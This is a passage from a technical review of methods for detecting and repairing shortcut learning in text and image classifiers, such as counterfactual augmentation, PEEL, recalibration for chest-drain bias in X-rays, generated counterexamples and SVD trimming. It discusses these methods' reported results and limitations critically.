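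McCoy and colleagues also tried a second challenge set, which Dasgupta and colleagues built from comparisons in 2018. For example, "the cat is not nastier than the dog" does not imply "the dog is not nastier than the cat." HANS contains no comparisons and uses a different vocabulary. After the augmentation, BERT's accuracy on invalid inferences rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. Its accuracy on valid inferences stayed at 100%, so the improvement did not come from labeling every inference invalid. McCoy and colleagues suggest that short sentences benefited more because most HANS sentences are short.

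### A second set of machine-written examples

Lin (2025), in *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets*, used two sets of 3,000 examples each. For the first, Lin took 500 SNLI examples with each label and had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrite each hypothesis twice, once to fit each of the other two labels. Lin added this set to SNLI's 550,000 training examples, trained ELECTRA-small on the combined data and tested it on both 3,000-example sets.

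| Test data | SNLI alone | With the first contrast set | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.0 | 89.1 | +0.1 |
| First contrast set | 83.2 | 90.6 | +7.4 |
| New contrast set | 85.0 | 87.9 | +2.9 |

The gain on the new set is 39% of the gain on the first. It closes 2.9 points of the 4.0-point gap between SNLI and the new set, or about 73%, but the percentage is unreliable because the gap is so small. The repaired network corrected about 141 of the original network's mistakes on the new set and made about 52 new ones, over half of them on neutral pairs.

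The 39% may be too low because Lin measured the 90.6% accuracy on the 3,000 training examples, so some of it may be memorisation. On held-out examples from the first set, the gain would probably be smaller, and 2.9 points would be a larger share of it. However, Gemini wrote both sets, and Lin doesn't explain how the changes in the two differ, so the second set may be an easy test. Lin also built the first set from SNLI's test examples, so the repaired network had trained on some of the test premises, which may have helped its SNLI score slightly.

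### Why edits to one feature can hide the others

Lin's examples are a machine-written version of counterfactually augmented data. In the usual method, a person changes as few words as possible to flip an example's label, and both versions go into the training data. As in Román Jaimes's repair set, the unchanged words then no longer predict the label. This is useful if those words are a shortcut, but Joshi and He (2021) point out in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that any core feature the editor leaves alone also stops predicting the label. If editors always flip the label by changing "eating" to "drinking", the network can learn to rely only on verbs and miss a change from "two children" to "three children".

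Joshi and He demonstrate this with a linear model. The label y is 1 or −1. Two groups of core features have means yμ₁ and yμ₂, the shortcut features have mean yμₛ, and all of them have random noise with variance 1. The squared length of μₛ is 1, and those of μ₁ and μ₂ add up to 1. Let m be the squared length of μ₁, so that m is the first group's share of the core signal. The learner fits y by least squares, with unlimited data:

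- With ordinary data, every feature gets a weight of one-third of its mean, including the shortcut features.
- If the edits move all the core features to the other class's average, the core features get half their means and the shortcut gets zero. This is the ideal model.
- If the edits move only the first group, that group gets μ₁/(1 + m). The second group and the shortcut both get zero.

Joshi and He measure error as the average squared difference from the ideal model's output on test data where the shortcut is pure noise. From the weights above, this works out as

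ordinary data: 1/6  incomplete edits: (1 − m) / (2(1 + m))

If the edits cover 30% of the core signal, the error is 0.27, compared with 0.17 for no edits. The two errors are equal at m = 1/2. Joshi and He give a higher threshold, about 0.767, which does not seem to follow from their definitions. With either threshold, edits that cover too little of the core signal increase the error, even though they remove the shortcut completely.

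They tested the idea on edited SNLI examples, sorted into six types by kind of edit. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of one type, and compared it with RoBERTa fine-tuned on 1,400 ordinary SNLI examples. The last two columns are averages over the five types missing from the edited training data.

| Edits in training | Same type: edited data | Same type: ordinary data | Other types: edited data | Other types: ordinary data |
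|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing single words | 79.7 | 75.2 | 67.5 | 72.2 |
| Inserting words | 79.3 | 74.9 | 65.9 | 72.3 |
| Replacing phrases | 75.3 | 76.8 | 72.3 | 71.9 |

Training on word replacements or insertions raised accuracy by over 4 points on the same type of edit but lowered it by 5 to 6 points on the others. In the worst case, training on insertions and testing on negation, accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 69.3% after training on ordinary data. Training on phrase replacements worked better on other types of edit, perhaps because phrase replacements include many kinds of change.

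Mixing in ordinary data seems to limit the damage. In a second experiment on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, edited versions made up only 683 of the 9,427 training examples. Training with word replacements improved accuracy on all five types tested, by 1.7 to 11.8 points. Training with negation edits lowered it by 2 to 3 points on two types. The other 8,744 examples probably kept the unedited core features useful.

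Editors can also strengthen a shortcut. In the edited SNLI data, hypotheses with a negation word were contradictions more often than in the original data. RoBERTa scored 49.6% on the negation stress test when trained on the edited data and 57.5% when trained on ordinary data. On MultiNLI pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions, the scores were 55.7% with the edited data and 63.3% with ordinary data.

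### When one repair strengthens another shortcut

Most image benchmarks, including Waterbirds, have one known shortcut, so they cannot reveal this kind of side effect. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built UrbanCars, a dataset with two shortcuts. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each photograph has a city or country background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Each cue matches the car in 95% of training images, and both are wrong in only 0.25%.

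Li and colleagues tried several repairs that use shortcut labels, including last-layer retraining and subsampling, which discards images until every labelled group is the same size. The last three columns show how far accuracy drops below the in-distribution figure when the background, the object or both are misleading. A negative number means accuracy is higher.

| Method | Shortcut labelled | In-distribution | Background | Object | Both |
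|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 97.6 | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Last-layer retraining | Background | 97.4 | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | Object | 97.4 | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |
| Subsampling | Background | 92.6 | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Subsampling | Object | 93.1 | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| Subsampling | Both | 71.1 | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |

Every repair that targeted one shortcut increased the accuracy drop caused by the other, and subsampling increased it the most. Once the backgrounds are balanced, the second object still matches the car in 95% of images and is the easiest cue left. A test that changed only the background would have made the repair look complete.

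Balancing both cues avoids the problem but leaves very little data. In UrbanCars, both cues are wrong in about 10 of each class's 4,000 training images. Eight groups of that size contain about 80 images in total, compared with about 800 in four groups when only one cue is balanced. This probably explains much of the fall in in-distribution accuracy to 71.1%.

Li and colleagues found a naturally occurring shortcut in ImageNet, where many training photographs of cartons have a Chinese watermark. Adding a similar watermark to the test images raised a standard network's accuracy on cartons by 30 points. After they retrained its last layer on images with altered textures, the network relied less on texture, but the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points. This is much weaker evidence than the UrbanCars results, because ImageNet has only 50 test images per class and the six-point difference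 amounts to three photographs.

Their remedy is to train a separate last layer for each kind of altered image. Another small classifier estimates which alteration a new image resembles and weights the last layers accordingly. On UrbanCars, this reduced the three drops to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, with in-distribution accuracy at 96.7%. The method doesn't need shortcut labels for individual images, but the developer must know what the shortcuts are and how to alter each one.

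### Partial coverage

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains these side effects with a model in which cues vote. If a cue is right in a fraction p of the training data, its vote has a strength of

s = log( p / (1 − p) )

A repair "covers" a shortcut by randomising it in the training data, which reduces its vote to zero. The network is right about an input whose core feature is correct if

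s(core) + votes of uncovered shortcuts that are right − votes of uncovered shortcuts that are wrong > 0

Suppose the core feature is right in 80% of the training data, the background in 95% and a nearby object in 90%, and the network weights each by its log-odds, which are 1.39, 2.94 and 2.20. When only the object is misleading, the total is 1.39 + 2.94 − 2.20 = 2.13, so the network is right. Covering the background, which had been compensating for the misleading object, removes 2.94 and leaves −0.81, so the network is now wrong.

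When both shortcuts are misleading, covering the background raises the total from −3.76 to −0.81, so the network is still wrong, but by less. Alavi proves that covering another shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy in this model, although it can badly lower accuracy on a group that previously did well. The UrbanCars results fit this, since every repair in the table reduced the drop when both cues were misleading. The developer only has to cover enough shortcuts that the core feature's vote exceeds the combined votes of the uncovered ones.

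Alavi tested the predictions on CIFAR-10 photographs of cats and dogs, with eight artificial shortcuts. Covering four of them lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on images where only some of the other four were misleading. Of the 15 groups of such images, 11 got significantly worse and none improved. The effect was smaller on a version of Waterbirds with watermarks as a second shortcut. Covering the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, but it raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Covering both shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

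The proposed remedy, PEEL, repeats four steps:

1. Propose edits that might change a shortcut, such as replacing the background.
2. Apply each edit to held-out images and discard the ones that seem to change the correct label.
3. Measure how much each edit moves the network's score, compared with harmless edits such as a horizontal flip. Keep the edits that move it more, after checking a sample of about 50 for altered labels.
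4. Retrain with the kept edits applied to every training image, and start again until no new edit stands out.

The third step uses the score because changed predictions can miss a shortcut. With eight shortcuts, altering one rarely changes the prediction because the other seven outweigh it. A test based on changed predictions found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while the score-based test found all eight.

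With exact edits, PEEL raised worst-group accuracy from 74.1% to 94.0% on Waterbirds and from 20.0% to 94.1% on UrbanCars, while in-distribution accuracy fell by only 0.1 and 1.2 points, respectively. Losses this small depend on strong core features. With four shortcuts on the cat and dog photographs, ordinary training reached 99.2% in distribution, but the animals alone were enough for only about 73%. A network that ignored all four shortcuts would therefore lose about 26 points. PEEL edits the whole training set, so these results do not show how well a few hundred examples would work.

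Exact edits were possible because the benchmark images consist of separate layers. When an image generator made the edits instead, worst-group accuracy was 80.0% on Waterbirds and 72.0% on UrbanCars. On CelebA it was 42.8%, slightly below the 44.8% from ordinary training. Only 14% to 43% of the accepted background edits on Waterbirds and UrbanCars changed the type of background. Edits that change the correct label are more harmful. In the watermarked version of Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when 5% of the background edits swapped the bird but kept the old label.

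### Number and variety

More examples of the same kind mainly improve accuracy on that kind. To test the effect of variety separately from the number of examples, Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 examples and increased the number of edit types from one to six. Accuracy on MultiNLI rose with each increase. They started with insertions, the type that transferred worst, so some of the rise may come from adding better types rather than more types.

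Joshi and He then added more edited examples without controlling the types of edit. Up to about 2,000 examples, the edited data gave better accuracy on MultiNLI than the same number of ordinary SNLI examples. Beyond that, the ordinary data did better. For BoolQ, adding more edited examples lowered the score on a different question-answering dataset. Joshi and He infer that new edits mostly repeated the old types, while new ordinary examples kept adding variety.

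The clearest case of accuracy leveling off despite more data comes from numerical reasoning. Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, fine-tuned BERT on pairs such as "more than 7 years" and "more than 2 years". When all the numbers in training were between 30 and 49, BERT did well on new sentences with numbers in that range. On numbers from 60 to 79 or 200 to 299, its accuracy stayed below 70% even after 20,000 examples and seemed to have stopped improving.

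Rozen and colleagues suspect that BERT memorised pairs of numbers. The range 30 to 49 allows only 400 ordered pairs, so 20,000 examples would show each one about 50 times. In another experiment, they used numbers from 2 to 999, which allow almost a million pairs, and BERT did well on new sentences after about 10,000 examples. It can't have memorised most of those pairs, so it probably learned something more general from the wider range. Their conclusion that BERT has an inherent weakness with numbers is therefore too strong, although they did not test this version on numbers above 999.

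Variety helps only where the network doesn't already generalise. Rozen and colleagues also taught BERT that "I baked him a cake" entails "I baked a cake for him". Training with one verb worked almost as well for other verbs, so adding many more would have helped little. But training on short, simple sentences gave worse results on long, complex ones, while training on complex sentences worked for both. With numbers, by contrast, sentence complexity made at most 3.2 points of difference after 3,000 examples, and the range of numbers was decisive.

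Larger repair sets can also reduce in-distribution accuracy more. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI fell by about 2% after fine-tuning on 4,000 examples of the verb construction, and by up to 6.5% in the number experiment, which used up to 100,000 examples. Rozen and colleagues attribute the larger drop partly to the larger number of examples, though the two tasks also differ.

Training on many families of rewrites can work better than training on a selected few. Alavi trained a language classifier on MultiNLI with twelve families of rewrites that preserve the label. Using all twelve raised accuracy on HANS from 59.0% to 64.7%, while using only the families that PEEL selected raised it to 62.4%.

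## Evidence from medical images and large language models

Shortcuts in hospital images occur naturally, so researchers have to notice them first and then find patients who break the pattern. The best-known example is the chest drain, a tube that doctors often insert to treat a pneumothorax (collapsed lung) by letting out the air that has leaked into the space around the lung. Many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" therefore show a drain. A classifier that relies on the drain does well on such data but misses untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

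### Correcting the scores and not the network

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, treat reliance on the drain as a calibration problem. A classifier is calibrated if about 70% of the images it scores at 70% show the disease. Ordinary training tends to calibrate the classifier separately for X-rays with and without a drain, so its scores reflect each group's disease rate, or prevalence. An X-ray with a drain therefore gets a higher score than the lung alone would justify.

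To remove this head start, a developer can convert every score r to the same reference prevalence:

r′ = ar / (ar + b(1 − r)), where a = π* / π and b = (1 − π*) / (1 − π)

Here π is the prevalence in the image's own group and π* is the reference prevalence. Suppose that 75% of patients with a drain and 25% of those without one have a pneumothorax, and that the reference is 50%. The correction lowers a score of 60% for a patient with a drain to 33% and raises a score of 40% for a patient without one to 67%, so the patient without a drain now ranks higher. In practice, Kina and Petersen leave the network's weights unchanged and fit a separate correction curve for each group on the validation data, weighting the images so that sick and healthy patients count equally.

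Their main data came from CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. CheXpert doesn't label drains, so they trained a network to detect them and kept only the X-rays on which it was most confident. The training set had 2,307 images and the validation set had 577. In both sets, 75% of the patients with a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 25% of the others.

The results are given as AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance. In the aligned test, the sick patients have a drain and the healthy ones don't, while the misaligned test reverses this. Kina and Petersen fine-tuned all of DenseNet, an image network. They froze MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight, two large networks pretrained on medical images, and added a small new classifier on top of each.

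| Network | Treatment | Aligned | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | Ordinary training | 0.995 | 0.23 |
| DenseNet | Last-layer retraining | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| DenseNet | Recalibration | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP | Ordinary training | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| MedSigLIP | Last-layer retraining | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| MedSigLIP | Recalibration | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| MedImageInsight | Ordinary training | 0.90 | 0.64 |
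| MedImageInsight | Last-layer retraining | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| MedImageInsight | Recalibration | 0.73 | 0.89 |

The unrepaired DenseNet usually ranked a healthy patient with a drain above a sick patient without one. Recalibration helped more than last-layer retraining on all three networks, and it also worked best on a second X-ray dataset. Kina and Petersen conclude that the DenseNet had learned to recognise the disease and that its final classifier was the main problem.

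The paper states that recalibration raised both DenseNet figures to 0.73, but the aligned figure actually fell to that level from 0.995. The drop matters because most patients in the original data are aligned. If we pair sick and healthy patients at random from that data, 56% of the pairs are aligned and 6% are misaligned. In the other 38%, both patients have a drain or neither does, and recalibration should leave their order unchanged. If the test results carry over to the original data, in-distribution AUROC falls by about 0.12. At least part of that loss is unavoidable, because the drain did help predict the label.

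On the two pretrained networks, the misaligned result ended up well above the aligned one. This may be because the correction went too far, or because untreated collapsed lungs are easier to see, since a working drain removes the air.

A practical drawback of the method is that it requires a drain label for each new patient. The test sets had only 100 images, and the detector that supplied the CheXpert drain labels was imperfect, with an AUROC of 0.84. Kina and Petersen did not vary the size of the validation set within either dataset, so a hospital can't use their results to estimate how many X-rays it would need.

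### Eight counterexamples per group

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five repairs when counterexamples are very scarce. They built eight datasets, each with 800 training images and 200 validation images. Four datasets had two rare groups and four had one. Each rare group had 8 training images and 2 validation images.

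Two of the eight datasets come from Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of lymph tissue from several hospitals, and the task is to detect breast cancer that has spread. Delzer and Bender took images from two hospitals whose slides naturally differ in colour and selected them so that colour predicted cancer. Their ninth dataset, Follicles, has 1,507 images of ovarian follicles, which the classifier must sort into resting and growing ones by their layers of cells. Growing follicles are usually larger, so size is a shortcut that arises without any such selection. The smallest group has 93 training images.

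All the repairs started from the same networks, which had no pretraining:

- Last-layer retraining used equal numbers from each group, which meant 32 images in total for the eight small datasets and 372 for Follicles.
- Group distributionally robust optimisation continued training every layer, with extra weight on the group with the highest loss.
- Projection (P-ClArC) estimated which direction in the network's features represents the shortcut and removed it.
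- A sensitivity penalty (RR-ClArC) used the same kind of direction but trained the network to respond to it less.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) generated new counterexamples with an image generator.

The table gives average group accuracy, the unweighted mean over the four groups. The first results column gives the average gain on the eight small datasets, calculated from the individual scores.

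| Repair | Mean gain, eight small datasets | Camelyon17, two rare groups | Camelyon17, one rare group | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 55.3 | 75.4 | 72.5 |
| Last-layer retraining | 3.4 | 63.2 | 81.8 | 82.7 |
| Group optimisation | 6.6 | 72.6 | 81.0 | 79.2 |
| Projection | 11.4 | 72.1 | 81.5 | 76.6 |
| Sensitivity penalty | 15.2 | 81.3 | 75.1 | 79.8 |
| Generated counterexamples | 20.4 | 78.7 | 75.4 | 83.9 |

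Generating counterexamples worked best overall and came first on six of the nine datasets, but on Camelyon17 with one rare group it lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Only group optimisation and projection raised the average on every dataset.

Last-layer retraining gained 10.2 points on Follicles and an average of 3.4 elsewhere. There are two possible explanations, which this comparison cannot separate. One is that Follicles had a larger repair set. Delzer and Bender think that eight images per group are too few to represent a varied group. The other is that the network had more errors to correct on Follicles, where it initially classified only 81.6% of the repair images correctly. The repair images came from the original training data, and in most cases the network already classified all 32 correctly, so the loss was close to zero and training had almost nothing to correct.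 New images would probably have helped more, as they did for Kirichenko and colleagues on CelebA.

Developers also need counterexamples to choose a repair's settings. With two validation images in a group, measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a bad setting can easily get both right by luck. Delzer and Bender found that validation scores were much too optimistic and sometimes favoured the wrong setting. Even on Follicles, which has more validation images, the validation data led them to reject a way of estimating the shortcut direction that would have raised the projection result from 76.6% to 81.1%. A developer with 20 counterexamples may therefore do better to keep a good share for validation than to train on nearly all of them.

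### Generating the missing counterexamples

Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, describe the generating method in detail. It works as follows:

1. An image generator changes a training image as little as possible until the classifier changes its answer.
2. A teacher, such as a medical expert, checks whether the correct label has changed too.
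3. If it hasn't, the classifier has reacted to something irrelevant. The new image joins the training data with the old label.
4. The developer trains the classifier further on the enlarged dataset and can then repeat the process.

Suppose that a classifier for blond hair relies on gender. Starting from an image of a blond woman, the generator may produce a blond man, because that change is enough to make the classifier predict "not blond". The teacher labels the hair as still blond, and the dataset gains an example of blond men, its rarest group. The method doesn't require anyone to identify the shortcut beforehand. It works even when the original data contain no counterexamples, in which case last-layer retraining on balanced groups is impossible.

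The method relies heavily on the teacher's decisions. When Bender and colleagues replaced them with random ones on a simple dataset of coloured squares, accuracy fell to chance. In most experiments the teacher was another network, trained on data without the shortcut, so the method had indirect access to many counterexamples that the other repairs lacked. Delzer and Bender generated four images for every training and validation image. At that rate, a human expert serving as the teacher would have to judge about 4,000 images for a dataset of 1,000. With the same effort, the expert might instead find some real counterexamples in a hospital's archive.

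Results also depend on the generator. On Camelyon17, the study's preferred generator raised average group accuracy from 55.3% to 78.7%, but two others lowered it and another left it unchanged. Varying the images at random, without regard to the classifier's mistakes, also left accuracy at 55.3%.

Pretraining reduced the benefit. When only a linear classifier was trained on top of UNI, a large network pretrained on microscope images, the method raised accuracy on Camelyon17 from 70.6% to 75.2%, while last-layer retraining reached 73.6%. Much of the 23-point gain without pretraining may therefore come from training the network to recognize cancer.

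The two papers share authors and report identical results for generated counterexamples, so the later one is not an independent confirmation. However, last-layer retraining raised performance on Camelyon17 from 55.3% to 71.9% in the 2025 paper and to 63.2% in the 2026 one. An 8.7-point difference between two implementations of such a simple method is a reason to distrust small differences between repairs at this scale.

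Bender and colleagues varied the total number of images while keeping the shortcut equally strong. Last-layer retraining and the sensitivity penalty failed with few images and improved quickly with more, but they never matched the generating method. However, these results come from coloured squares and from celebrity photographs with an added watermark. None of the three studies varied the number of counterexamples on medical images.

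They also do not show how many of its own images a hospital would need to repair a model adopted from elsewhere, or how much accuracy the model would then lose at the original hospital. The adopting hospital could fine-tune the model on a few hundred images, but someone would have to test it again at the original hospital to measure the loss. The two-hospital data from Camelyon17 cannot replace that test, because both hospitals were already in the training data.

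### Finding the counterexamples

Every repair in Delzer and Bender's comparison except the generating method requires knowing which images break the shortcut. They tested whether spectral relevance analysis could identify these images automatically. This analysis maps what influenced the classifier's decision on each image, then groups images with similar maps. Ideally, one group contains the images that the classifier judged by the shortcut.

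The analysis grouped images reliably only for the coloured squares. On the watermarked photographs, it assigned 30 images to one rare group, but only 20% of them belonged there. On one version of Camelyon17, it picked out images with a black bar across them and missed the colour difference. It produced no usable groups for blond hair and gender. Automatic clustering nearly always failed, so Delzer and Bender had to draw the groups by hand, and they had the advantage of knowing what to look for. On Follicles, the resulting grouping errors lowered the score of last-layer retraining from 82.7% to 76.1%.

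Text is easier to search, because many of its shortcuts are words that a program can count. Román Jaimes ranked two-word phrases in SNLI by

log(count of the phrase with the label) × log( P(label | phrase) / P(label) )

The first factor favours common phrases and the second informative ones. Without the logarithm on the count, the top phrase for contradiction was "in the", which is common but predicts almost nothing. With the logarithm, the top phrase was "nobody is", and the list also included "is sleeping" and "a cat".

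A count of this kind finds cues in the data but cannot show that a classifier uses them. Ravuru and Srivastava tested whether a classifier uses a cue by editing the cue out and checking whether the prediction changed. Their search also finds cues that are not fixed phrases. A language model is given unlabelled examples and generates surface patterns, such as "the hypothesis is more than 1.5 times as long as the premise", each written as a line of code that returns true or false. On MultiNLI it generated 625 patterns. After removing faulty and duplicate patterns, the program kept those that predicted a label in one part of the data and again in another, then selected the top ten.

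GPT-4o made the edits, and a different language model checked them. In a manual audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label.

The editing test showed that the models didn't rely on every strong cue. The odds of contradiction were ten times higher when the premise contained a word like "every" and the hypothesis one like "never", yet neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on the combination. RoBERTa also didn't rely on three other contradiction cues that BERT used, though it did rely on negation words in the hypothesis. In film reviews, the method found words such as "terrible" and "superb" but no sign that BERT used them as shortcuts. Retraining the last layer to ignore those words didn't improve accuracy.

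The patterns can then define the groups for a repair. On CivilComments, last-layer retraining with these groups raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% and lowered average accuracy by 1.6 points, from 92.6% to 91.0%. The worst-group gain equals 38% of the original gap between average and worst-group accuracy. This retraining used no human labels for the identities mentioned in the comments. Kirichenko and colleagues reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.1% with such labels. A simpler search for single words, followed by the same statistical checks, led to 68.2%.

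The same repair failed on MultiNLI, where BERT lost 3.4 points of in-distribution accuracy and gained no robustness. The best method there trained the classifier alongside a simple model that had access only to the shortcuts, which made the main classifier less likely to learn them. It raised accuracy on HANS by 12.6 points to 65.0% and lowered accuracy on MultiNLI by at most 1.2 points. The HANS score had a standard deviation of 4.4 points over three seeds, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

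The search can only find shortcuts that fit into a short test on the text. Topic, tone and writing style mostly don't.

Evidence on sample size is also missing for language models with natural shortcuts. Ravuru and Srivastava's main comparisons vary the search and the type of repair but not the number of repair examples. The curves by Petrov and Román Jaimes come from a network with 14 million weights. Moya and colleagues tested a range of sample sizes on a model with a billion weights, but they had planted its shortcuts. A developer cannot tell from these results whether a modern language model with a natural shortcut needs 100 counterexamples or 10,000.

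### Trimming the fine-tuning update

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, avoid the question by using no repair set. They start from the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. For each weight matrix,

ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(base) = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The singular value decomposition writes the fine-tuning update as a sum of simple changes, ordered from largest to smallest. Sun and Troitskii add only the first k terms to the base weights and discard the rest (the tail). They propose that fine-tuning puts broad knowledge of the task in the large terms and less consistent patterns, including shortcuts, in the tail.

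They tested the idea on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters and on Gemma 3 1B. The tasks were CivilComments, MultiNLI, FEVER and Quora question pairs. The gap is accuracy on examples where the shortcut works minus accuracy on examples where it fails, and the table shows how far trimming reduced it.

| Model | CivilComments | MultiNLI | FEVER | Quora pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
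| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 68% | 41% | 42% | 45% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 42% | 23% | 34% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60% | 45% | 44% | 38% |

These results come from keeping 5% to 20% of the terms. The abstract gives a reduction of up to fivefold on CivilComments, but the largest reduction in the table is 68%, or about threefold.

Keeping the smallest terms or a random selection worked less well, so the order of the terms matters. But trimming also moves the model back towards its base version, which never learned the shortcut. Sun and Troitskii showed this with film reviews in which a planted marker identified every negative review. The fine-tuned model scored 51% on a balanced test, and trimming raised this to 87%, close to the base model's 88%, so the repair had undone the fine-tuning. They acknowledge that this may also explain part of the improvement on the four main tasks. Averaging the old and new weights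 would be a natural comparison, but they didn't include it among their controls.

Accuracy fell by less than 2 points in every case, partly because Sun and Troitskii tried many levels of trimming and reported the one with the largest reduction among those that stayed within this limit. They seem to have used the same data to choose the level and to measure the result. Choosing the level also requires examples with known shortcuts, so a developer still needs some counterexamples, even if none are used for training.

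The test sets give every group equal weight, so the loss of under 2 points also doesn't measure the drop in in-distribution accuracy. Suppose a model gets 90% of ordinary examples and 70% of counterexamples right, and trimming changes these to 84% and 76%. The gap shrinks by 60% and the balanced average stays at 80%. But if 90% of the original data are ordinary examples, in-distribution accuracy falls from 88% to 83.2%.
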